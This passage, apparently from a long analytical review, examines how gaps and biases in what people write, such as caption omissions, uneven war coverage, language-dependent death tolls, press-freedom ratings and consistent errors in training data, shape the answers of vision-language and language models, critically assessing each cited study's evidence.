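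The figure for positions covers only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". It excludes "on" because people mostly use it in phrases like "on sale", so the true share of captions with any spatial language is higher. Still, almost any photograph with two objects could be captioned with one of these terms, so people omit positions nearly all the time. Photographs are selective too. Kamath and colleagues found that few of the images in one of their samples contained more than two of the same object, so a model would have had few examples from which to learn to count to seven even if every caption gave the number.

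### Four tests

They then tested whether models could do what the captions rarely describe. Each test shows a model an image and asks it to choose among captions or, in some cases, to give a number:

- Position: 412 images of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other.
- Counting: 507 images with between two and ten of something.
- Negation: 800 images, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", only one of which is true.
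- Time: 200 images from just before or just after an event.

People got essentially everything right. The next table lists three models' scores alongside the estimated share of their training text that described the same kind of thing. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and this version was trained on LAION. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo write text about an image.

| | Position: text / score | Counting: text / score | Negation: text / score | Time: text / score |
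|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 0.1% / 26% | 1.7% / 60% | 0.1% / 13% | 0.2% / 59% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | 4.7% / 62% | 6.0% / 49% | 1.4% / 28% | 0.6% / 75% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 2.2% / 88% | 16.8% / 84% | 3.2% / 41% | 0.3% / 81% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 11% | 25% | 50% |

CLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". Given a picture of a red car, it would tend to choose "a car that is not red", since the word "red" matches the picture.

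Kamath and colleagues also compared 32 versions of CLIP, with different numbers of parameters and up to two billion training images. More computing power steadily improves how well CLIP recognises objects, but it didn't improve its handling of position or time. It barely helped with negation, where the error rate stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but at that rate CLIP would need several orders of magnitude more computing power to match people.

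They conclude that scale can't fix the problem, because a larger collection of captions has the same gaps. This is convincing for CLIP but less so for vision-language models in general, since LLaVA-1.5 improved from 38% to 62% on position when it grew from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. The larger size didn't help with negation and made little difference to counting and time.

They also argue that speakers of every language leave out the same things. Their evidence is that a CLIP model trained partly on captions translated from other languages did no better overall. But its counting score fell from 43% to 23%, which is hard to explain by what people leave out of captions. The comparison uses only one model of each kind, so something else about their training may have caused the difference.

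### The same photographs with different instructions

The best evidence about the captions themselves comes from an experiment. Kamath and colleagues took 100 photographs and had people caption all of them under four sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets. COCO's instructions ask for a description but tell people not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. Those for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, which is part of Molmo's training data, ask for numbers and positions. Kamath and colleagues wrote the fourth set, which asks for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions included each kind:

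| | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | All four requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The photographs were the same each time, so the differences must come from how people chose to describe them. In the formula for how events become text, the state of the world stayed fixed while the reporting and wording factors changed. A model trained only on the COCO captions would have almost no evidence that anything happens before or after a photograph.

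When asked for longer captions, people said more of what they already tended to say. When they had to write captions of at least 50 words for the first 50 photographs under the COCO instructions, the share that included positions or numbers roughly doubled, but none included negation or time.

Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to caption a whole training set this way. Instead, they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to match the share that their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. When only 6.9% of the same number of examples involved counting, the score rose to 50.7%. This suggests that the mix of data matters, but the gain is small. The extra examples also came from an existing set of counting questions, so this didn't test captions written under the new instructions.

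### Why colours were easier

Larger language models learned that bananas are yellow, but larger CLIP models didn't learn to tell left from right. Kamath and colleagues give two reasons why colours are easier for vision-language models. Colour words are common in captions, and they mean much the same thing whatever they describe. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. This is harder with "before", because "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

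The second reason can't explain the results for GPT-3 and PaLM, which had no images to learn from. A more likely explanation is that the colour of bananas is one fact about a whole category, so a model that has learned it from a single children's book can use it for every banana. The number of cats in a new photograph can't be learned from a book. The model has to learn to count, and for that it needs many examples in which the caption gives the number. "Scale" also means different things in the two experiments, because the largest PaLM model has hundreds of times as many parameters as any of the CLIP models.

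If a shortage of descriptions holds vision-language models back, models with more of the relevant text should do better. The comparison of CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo only partly supports this. Molmo has the most text about counting and negation and scores highest on both. But LLaVA-1.5 has about twice as much text about positions and time as Molmo and scores lower on both. LLaVA-1.5 also has more text about counting than CLIP and scores lower, though the counting images came from CLIP's training data. Kamath and colleagues point out that Molmo also learned from the coordinates of objects in images, which their word search didn't count. A model can evidently learn where objects are without a verbal description.

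CLIP's training method is another possible cause, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. To match a photograph of a cat and a dog with its caption, CLIP usually only has to recognise the two animals, because few of the other captions it is choosing from will mention both. It can therefore ignore "left of" even when the caption includes it, so better captions alone might not have been enough to teach it what the phrase means.

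Their results for models with undisclosed training data give a further check:

| | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 98% | 86% | 56% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 91% | 22% | 95% |
| o1 | 98% | 88% | 65% | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 88% | 49% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 92% | 42% | 84% |

These models date from 2024, and their developers have since released much more capable ones, so the scores show how quickly the problem was shrinking but not how much of it remains. By then, models had nearly solved position. Qwen2-VL matched the best position score in this table with only 7 billion parameters, fewer than the version of LLaVA-1.5 that scored 62%. Size alone therefore can't explain the improvement, which supports Kamath and colleagues' emphasis on data. But we don't know what data these developers used, so we can't tell whether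 they collected fuller descriptions or solved the problem some other way.

Negation was still difficult. OpenAI's GPT-4o did slightly worse than guessing, while its o1 model, trained to reason at length before answering, got nearly two-thirds right. Judging by their other scores, both could see what was in the pictures, so at least some of GPT-4o's errors may have come from how it handled the word "not" in the question. If so, its developers might not have needed captions that mention absent objects to correct them.

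## Wars and press freedom: events compared with the coverage they receive

With a photograph, researchers can see what the caption leaves out. With a war, they need a second record of what happened. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared two databases for this purpose. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Dataset (ACLED) lists individual acts of political violence and protests around the world. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, indexes news articles, and Nemkova used it to count English-language articles about conflict. For each of 22 countries, Nemkova averaged the monthly figures from January 2020 to February 2026 and calculated

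attention ratio = articles per month / conflict events per month

| | Articles per event |
|---|---|
| Myanmar | 0.29 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 |
| Lebanon | 6.51 |
| Iran | 12.12 |
| Belarus | 15.34 |
| Israel | 63.9 |

Israel had about 220 times as many articles per event as Myanmar. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, 1.1 million, but its number of articles per event was moderate because it also had the most events, 266,664. The seven countries with the fewest articles per event were Myanmar, Yemen and five countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

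Like the count of mentions per crash, this ratio isn't a reporting rate, because it compares the English-language press with a broader set of reports rather than with the violence itself. ACLED's staff compile its data from news reports, messages from aid organisations and government sources, so an attack that nobody wrote about is missing from both databases. Nemkova argues, plausibly, that the true gap is even larger, because ACLED probably misses more events in countries with few journalists. For Belarus and Poland, which had almost no armed conflict, the ratio mostly reflects politics. Much of the Polish coverage was about refugees from Ukraine.

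### Forecasts from a country's name

Nemkova then tested whether language models are worse at predicting wars that get less coverage. The test asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise above 130% of their recent level over a 30-day period. In the main condition, the prompt gave only the country's name and the dates.

For comparison, Nemkova used three simple methods. The first always outputs yes. The second, "persistence", outputs yes if deaths in the past two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before. The third is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs were 11 figures about recent violence and did not include the country's name.

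The score, F1, combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) with recall (the share of escalations that the method caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Up to 2 articles per event | 2 to 10 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases (escalations) | 210 (53) | 330 (74) | 120 (5) |
| Persistence | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 |
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
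| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

Llama answered yes in all 210 cases from the least covered countries. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from the most covered ones, so it missed all five escalations, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that language models categorize countries instead of forecasting.

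The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The regression's inputs included recent deaths and the baseline that defines an escalation. Nemkova writes that the language models had all of the regression's information plus their own knowledge, but a model can't work out from the name "South Sudan" how many people died there in the past two weeks. The test covered the last 30 months of the data, and about two-thirds of those months came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the model couldn't have learned about them in training.

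A forecaster who can't tell one month from another does best by always giving the same answer. Suppose a share p of the cases are escalations, and the forecaster answers yes to a random share q of all cases. Precision is then p on average and recall is q, so

F1 ≈ 2pq / (p + q)

This is highest when q is 1, which means always answering yes. In the least covered countries, the maximum is 0.403, the same as Llama's score. When escalations are rare, a forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible should always answer no. GPT-4o answered no every time in the most covered countries and was right 115 times out of 120.

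Llama's constant answers don't follow the amount of coverage, either. Nemkova's results for individual countries show that it also answered yes in all 30 cases for Israel, which has by far the most articles per event, and in all 30 for Ukraine. It may simply have answered yes for countries it associates with war.

The scores for the most covered countries are based on only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel, so they are close to meaningless. In the least covered countries, Llama narrowly beat the regression, although according to the abstract, the regression outperformed both models in every tier.

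When Nemkova added event counts to the prompt, the models did worse except in the most covered countries. The counts were monthly, covered the three months before the period that the regression's inputs described, and left out deaths, which the models had to predict. Part of the drop also comes from the choice of score. In the least covered countries, Llama answered yes less often, but its precision rose from 0.252 to 0.300, slightly above the regression's 0.291. GPT-4o did handle the counts badly. In the middle coverage tier, its precision fell from 0.281 to 0.155, below the 0.224 that random answers would have given. But it is an old model, and newer ones may not have the same problem.

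### Predicting events before anyone reports them

Forecasting is still one of the better ways to test a model's knowledge of the world. A model answering a question about last year's war may be repeating an article, but no article yet describes next month's events, so it has to work out what is likely to happen. If it judged how often events happen by how often they are reported, it would predict too many plane crashes and too few motorcycle crashes, and the outcomes would show the error.

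Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare AI bots with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, the two groups answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The platform's own bots received background on each question, the exact criteria for deciding its answer, the current date and a long news summary, which is far more information than a country's name and a date. With news summaries, even a bot based on GPT-4o came fourth among the bots in the third quarter of 2024.

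The gap between the bots and the professionals has since almost disappeared. The team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by only 0.26 that summer. The last difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). This result refutes any general claim that language models can't forecast, though it doesn't prove that the two teams are exactly equal, and four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, but the institute had last polled its comparison group, people with outstanding forecasting records, in 2024.

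These results are weaker evidence about neglected wars. Typical Metaculus questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public, and the press follows both companies closely. The bots also read current news, so their scores measure what a model can do with good reporting as well as what it learned in training.

A forecaster can't repeat an existing report, but forecasting separates knowledge of events from knowledge of reporting only when the record used to decide the answer is nearly complete. Suppose the question is how many deaths ACLED will record in Myanmar next month. A forecaster who answered with the true number would be wrong if ACLED missed half of the deaths. To do well, the forecaster would have to predict both the violence and how much of it ACLED would record.

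### The same airstrike in two languages

A researcher can also isolate the effect of reporting by holding the event fixed and changing who writes about it. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) did this in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* by changing the language of the question. They took 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's (UCDP) dataset of conflict events. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, how many people each strike had killed. Each question gave the strike's date and place, and they asked it 50 times in each side's language.

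GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls in the attacker's language. Its figures were 34 ± 11% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. For each strike, they measured the gap relative to the midpoint of the two estimates:

gap = (Arabic estimate − Hebrew estimate) / [½ × (Arabic estimate + Hebrew estimate)]

The effect is slightly smaller than "34% lower" suggests. If the estimates for a strike were 11.7 deaths in Arabic and 8.3 in Hebrew, the difference would count as a 34% gap, but the Hebrew figure would be only 29% below the Arabic one.

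The amount of text in each language doesn't explain the pattern. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, but Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish, and in both conflicts the higher death toll came in the language of the people under attack.

The model was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 such answers in Hebrew versus 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish versus none in Kurdish. Many of the Turkish answers described 13 dead soldiers in a cave, although the question was about Turkish bombs. These answers seem to come from a famous event in 2021, when the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, killed 13 Turkish captives.

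When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in each Israeli strike, the wording also differed by language. The Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

Steinert and Kazenwadel searched for Arabic news reports from the day of each strike and the next three days to check whether GPT-3.5 was copying exaggerated death tolls from the Arabic press. The tolls in those reports matched the UCDP figures, but GPT-3.5's estimates were much higher in both languages. The lower Hebrew estimates were therefore closer to the record on average, though probably not because the model had more information about the strikes in Hebrew. Steinert and Kazenwadel think that GPT-3.5 couldn't connect a strike with its own death toll and used numbers from more famous strikes, or running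 totals for a whole war. Deadly strikes get more coverage, particularly in the victims' language, so these numbers tend to be too high.

This explanation is reasonable, but the match between the news and the UCDP data is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dataset relies largely on international news reports. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) shows that for 76% of UCDP's events, only one trusted source gave a death toll. Steinert and Kazenwadel found a Turkish report with a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes, and it gave one death where the dataset gave five. They couldn't search the Hebrew or Kurdish press, so they didn't compare coverage on both sides of the same conflict.

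GPT-3.5 also translated the questions, and native speakers checked only a sample. A garbled place name in Kurdish could have made the right strike harder for the model to identify. The design shows that GPT-3.5 didn't have a single estimate for each strike that it expressed in different languages, but not whether the differences between languages came from what people had written, the model's weaker command of some languages, or both.

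A small check with GPT-4, using ten strikes from each conflict, gave differences in the same direction. More recently, *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined citations to news outlets in 16 countries and found that language still affects which sources AI systems use. When users asked in a country's own language, state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. A model that searches the web can therefore reflect one community's reporting when it answers, regardless of what it learned in training.

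### One picture under different place names

What a model has learned from text about a place may override what an image shows. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* with 27 models that accept images and text, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They showed each model overhead images taken before and after 43 disasters and asked whether the buildings were damaged. They varied only a sentence naming a place, which never mentioned a disaster.

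| Place named | False reports of damage | Real damage detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The true place, where a disaster happened | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place without well-known disasters | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Adding the date of the disaster to the true place raised false reports to 21.6%.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much ten open models knew about each disaster, using text alone. The better the models knew a disaster, the more naming its place and date raised false reports (a rank correlation of 0.55). The correlation was only 0.26 with the death toll and 0.24 with mentions on the web. For four recent disasters, they tested only models that didn't recognise the event. Naming the place and date did not increase the open models' false reports, which went from 5.9% to 3.6%. When they attached the places and dates of famous disasters to the same images, the figure rose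 to 23.7%.

Some of this is sensible, since a picture of Beirut's port taken just after the explosion of August 2020 probably does show damage, and models that knew when a disaster had happened didn't report extra damage for earlier dates. But the researchers had asked what the image showed. A probe could tell damaged from intact areas with an AUC of 0.86, with or without the place name, so the models still had the visual information when their knowledge of the disaster changed their answers.

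This happened even when the models weren't told a location. Chen and colleagues showed models 204 images of undamaged residential areas and asked separately where each image came from and whether it showed damage. For images from countries without a recent major conflict, the open models reported damage 19.3% of the time when they had guessed a country with such a conflict, and 6.9% of the time otherwise. Ukraine made up 58% of the wrong guesses of a conflict country, including guesses for some images from Canada.

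Ukraine had both the most articles and the most conflict events in Nemkova's data, so the model's guess might reflect either coverage or the true frequency of violence. The comparison of famous and unrecognised disasters is better evidence that coverage matters, because it shows that a disaster affects a model's answers only if the model has learned about it. Models may make the opposite error about places whose disasters received little coverage. Naming a place without well-known disasters made the models miss real damage they would otherwise have detected.

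### Free presses and their critics

Heavy coverage can also make a country look worse than it is, if its journalists are free to write about its faults. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, suggest that this has affected how language models rate press freedom. They had six models answer the questionnaire behind Reporters Without Borders' annual World Press Freedom Index for 180 countries. It has 117 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a country awards broadcasting licences transparently. The researchers converted the answers into scores out of 100.

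| | Countries scored below the index | Estimated average difference |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97% | −16.8 |
| Gemini | 96% | −16.8 |
| Qwen | 93% | −16.0 |
| Falcon | 89% | −16.6 |
| Mistral | 87% | −11.9 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | −5.6 |

The abstract gives a range of 71% to 93%, but the results go up to 97%. Changing the order of the possible answers made little difference.

The models were harshest on the freest countries. Loaiza and colleagues fitted a line to the differences:

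model score − index score = α + β × index score

Across all six models, β was −0.251. If the index rates one country 10 points freer than another, the models' shortfall is about 2.5 points larger for the freer country.

Perhaps journalists in free countries publish a lot of criticism, including criticism of restrictions on the press, while authoritarian governments suppress it. If so, a model that judged press freedom by counting complaints would underrate the countries where people can complain. In the formula for how events become text, the same violation would have a higher reporting factor in a free country than in an authoritarian one.

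The idea is plausible, but they didn't measure coverage, and their result has a simpler possible explanation. A slope of −0.251 means that the models' scores rise by about 7.5 points for every 10 points on the index. A model that often chose a middle answer because it was unsure would produce the same pattern without any bias in its training text. Such a model would also rate the least free countries too high, so middle answers alone can't explain why the models rated nearly every country too low. But a general tendency to rate countries too low, combined with some middle answers, could explain both results.

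Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, provide some of the missing evidence about coverage. They traced state media through training data to models' answers, and found that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. In a few languages, state media make up a large share of the web data a model can learn from, up to 17.8% for Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). These findings support the part of the explanation about censorship, but they don't show that self-criticism by free presses lowers their countries' scores.

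The models' ratings probably reflect their developers' choices as well as coverage. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, scored China almost 20 points above the index, and four of the other five models also rated their developers' home countries more favourably than their other ratings would predict. If all six had been trained only on roughly the same web pages, they should have rated China about equally. The differences may come from how developers selected the training text or from later training on which answers to give.

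The index also measures press freedom indirectly. Journalists, researchers and human rights defenders fill in its questionnaire, and only a fifteenth of a country's official score comes from counting abuses against journalists and news outlets. Experts in a free country may describe a minor restriction as serious, or experts elsewhere may have grown used to worse ones. Loaiza and colleagues show that the models disagree with these experts, but have no separate record of censorship to determine which is closer to the truth.

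## Training on contradictory answers: when consistent errors are learned like truths

Mathematical answers are easier to check than claims about press freedom, so researchers can train a model on mathematical sources that contradict each other and measure which answers it learns.

### Popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) showed early on, in *TruthfulQA*, that language models repeat common falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only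 that you smash a mirror, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Some of this comes from how Lin and colleagues chose and scored the questions. They tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which produced 437 of the 817 questions. They also counted "no comment" as truthful, which favours models that give uninformative answers. But another family of models, which they hadn't used for the selection, also got worse with size. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This is good evidence that the larger models had learned the misconceptions. However, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites later work in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size.

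TruthfulQA doesn't show why a model learns one answer over another. A popular myth may be more common in the training text than its correction, or it may fit better with other things people write.

### Every problem solved twice

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, controlled for frequency and format. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and put each in the training text twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. He then trained small transformers from scratch on this text alone.

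The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x, for example, simplifies to 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus the errors were random, so the wrong solution might contain a slip that leads to 2x + 11. In the other version, one false rule applied to every problem of the same type, so someone who knew the rule could predict every wrong answer. The rule might be to multiply only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and makes the answer 2x + 5.

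### How a model can win every comparison without preferring the truth

The usual test compares the probabilities a model assigns to a correct and an incorrect solution. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct solution gets the higher probability.

Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are right, and the wrong half is split evenly among four different answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. Pair accuracy is 100% because the right answer is more probable than each wrong one, even though the four wrong answers together are as probable as the right one.

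Krestnikov's solution is to add up all the wrong answers:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, regardless of the number of possible wrong answers. He could calculate it because he had written the program that produced the errors and could list every wrong solution it might have given, an average of 12 per problem. Only one per problem appeared in the corpus, but a model that hasn't memorized which one will spread its probability over several of them, which raises its pair accuracy.

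The table shows the results for both kinds of error. A model that matches the training frequencies would score 50% in the last three columns.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
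| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model favoured correct answers over random errors by only 9 points, although its pair accuracy suggested a gap of 37. A model of the same size gave almost the same share of correct answers (59.4%) when trained on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution.

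The low shares for the smaller models don't mean that they preferred errors, because a small model gives some probability to strings it has never seen, and the sum counts all of it against the correct answer. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and 64.1% at 3.5 million. The small models could therefore have a weak preference for the truth that the measure doesn't detect.

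No model preferred the correct answer over one that followed a consistent false rule. The shares were slightly below 50%, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%.

Krestnikov also tried this on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. He replaced names consistently in half of the text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models chose the true paragraph in 46–49% of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each paragraph has only one false version.

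### Errors that a model can predict

In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how easily a model could learn which wrong answer goes with which problem. He added one of ten fixed amounts to the result of a multiplication. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount. If the amount for 7 were +3, for example, 12 × 7 would come out as 87 instead of 84. In harder versions, the amount depended on the last digits of two or three numbers. The table gives the results for a model with 474 million parameters, on problems it hadn't seen in training.

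| What determines the wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| Last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| Last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| Last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.9% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model couldn't predict the error. In models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was also above 50% for random errors, close to 50% for the consistent rule, and below 50% for the one-digit version.

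The 43.4% is weak evidence that the model preferred the false system. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the digit picked out, the correct one got 65% of the probability. Very roughly, the model gave 43% to the correct answer, 23% to that wrong answer and the remaining third to other wrong answers. The model may just have been less sure of its multiplication. Krestnikov acknowledges this but can't check, because he deleted the trained models after the evaluation.

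### The claims about compression

Krestnikov's title refers to an explanation he no longer claims to have shown. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely words take fewer bits to encode. One short rule generates all the correct solutions, while random errors have to be stored one at a time. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one. If training favours whatever compresses best, it should favour truth over random errors but not over a consistent false rule. As the false system gets more complicated, training should favour the truth more strongly.

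The first version of the paper supported that last prediction with models trained on several false rules, one chosen at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. But the second rule raised accuracy by giving the model two wrong answers to split its probability between. The corrected share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

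Krestnikov then tested a single false rule with between 1 and 64 arbitrary constants. As the rule got longer, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all the wrong answers the rule could have produced fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. He withdrew the claim that models reject complicated falsehoods more strongly, along with his earlier claims that models of every size favour the truth and that they score below chance against consistent errors.

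The figure of 55.6% is also an exception to his main result. A rule with one constant is perfectly consistent and gives only one wrong answer per problem, but the correct answer still had an advantage at every model size. Krestnikov has no explanation, but he notes that this rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution and left the rest correct, so perhaps a false rule does worse when it is surrounded by correct work.

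### Learning which source to believe

Krestnikov's models could not tell who had written a solution. Real text usually contains clues to its source, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn to use them, even when the source label is a random string. They gave 4,000 famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on labelled statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Questions and answers elsewhere in the data either supported these statements (xyz was a queen) or contradicted them.

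The model's preference for the reliable string held across 20 repetitions. When the string matched a statement's reliability only 95% of the time in the first round, the model still relied on the string more than on whether the particular statement agreed with the answers. When the string matched 50% of the time, the model ignored it.

They don't know what causes this. A probe on the model's activations failed to identify which string had come with an alias, so the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model also did better on statements with a completely new string than on those with the reliable one, which fits badly with the idea that it had learned to trust the reliable source.

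The effect was much larger in *Taken out of context* (2023), where researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. "TechNews" might say that a chatbot does one task and "BusinessNews" that it does another. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included examples of what they did. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 did:

| Examples that agreed with TechNews | Answers that agreed with TechNews |
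|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

To explain both findings, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that models infer how reliable a source is from how well its statements fit the rest of the data. Experiments with larger training runs support a related but weaker claim. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven-eighths of the training data was junk, and models stored more of the useful facts when a special token marked the useful documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learn more efficiently when each document includes its web address. It suggests that models may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that the addresses may only help them organise the training data. Neither experiment tests whether a model favours the more accurate of two sources that disagree.

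In all these experiments, "reliable" means "agrees with the rest of the training data". If the examples in the chatbot experiment had all been wrong in the same way as TechNews, the training data would have favored following TechNews just as it favors following a reliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way, because so much other text appears to support them.

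### Telling two camps apart

Joshi and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognise groups of truthful writers, who share a style and agree on many facts. They tested the idea by training a small transformer on equations from seven imaginary writers. The equations used four made-up operations, each with two possible meanings, one of which the researchers called true and the other false. For example, an operation applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it means addition, or 1 if it means subtraction.

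Three of the writers used all four operations, two mostly with the true meanings and one mostly with the false ones. The other four writers used only three of the operations. When one of these four was truthful about those three, the model predicted the true meaning for the fourth. The model no longer did this when the first three writers were each truthful about a different pair of operations, because there was no longer a truthful group to recognise.

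But the researchers had picked the "true" meanings at random, and the model was just as likely to predict that a consistently false writer would also be false about the fourth operation. It had learned that there were two groups of writers and who belonged to each, but the equations contained no information about which group was right.

Something similar may happen in larger models. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. By their own judgement, its truthfulness on the other questions rose from 32% to 58%. Training it on false answers reduced the figure to 7%. The questions have little to do with one another, so the model was probably switching between kinds of answer it already knew. It may also have learned that "no" is often the right answer on this test.

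### An error that every reporter shares

Suppose ten websites give the year a bridge opened. Five correctly give 1932, and the other five each have a different typing error. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives 1932 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 10%, so its most likely answer is right. If the five wrong sites had all copied 1923 from the same press release, the two years would be tied. If all ten sites had copied it, the model would give 1923 a probability of 100%, and nothing on the ten pages would indicate an error.

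It therefore helps in practice if errors are scattered rather than consistent, even if the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov had his 86-million-parameter models solve problems themselves, always choosing the most likely next character. Those trained on random errors got 53% right, compared with 36% for those trained on a consistent false rule. A consistent false rule misleads the model more often when false solutions outnumber correct ones. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, his smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90%.

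Disagreement can reveal an error only if the reporters make their mistakes independently, as with the repeated calls about fallen trees. An overseer who asks a model how confident it is, or checks its answer against several documents, will find careless mistakes more easily than a mistake that everyone copied from the same place.

### From small models to large ones

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and his numbers shouldn't be applied to them. The 9-point advantage for correct answers may not hold even for all small models. At about 413 million parameters, a model with the older GPT-2 design had a share of 51.2% against random errors, barely above chance, while a similarly sized model with the newer Qwen3 design had 56.8%.

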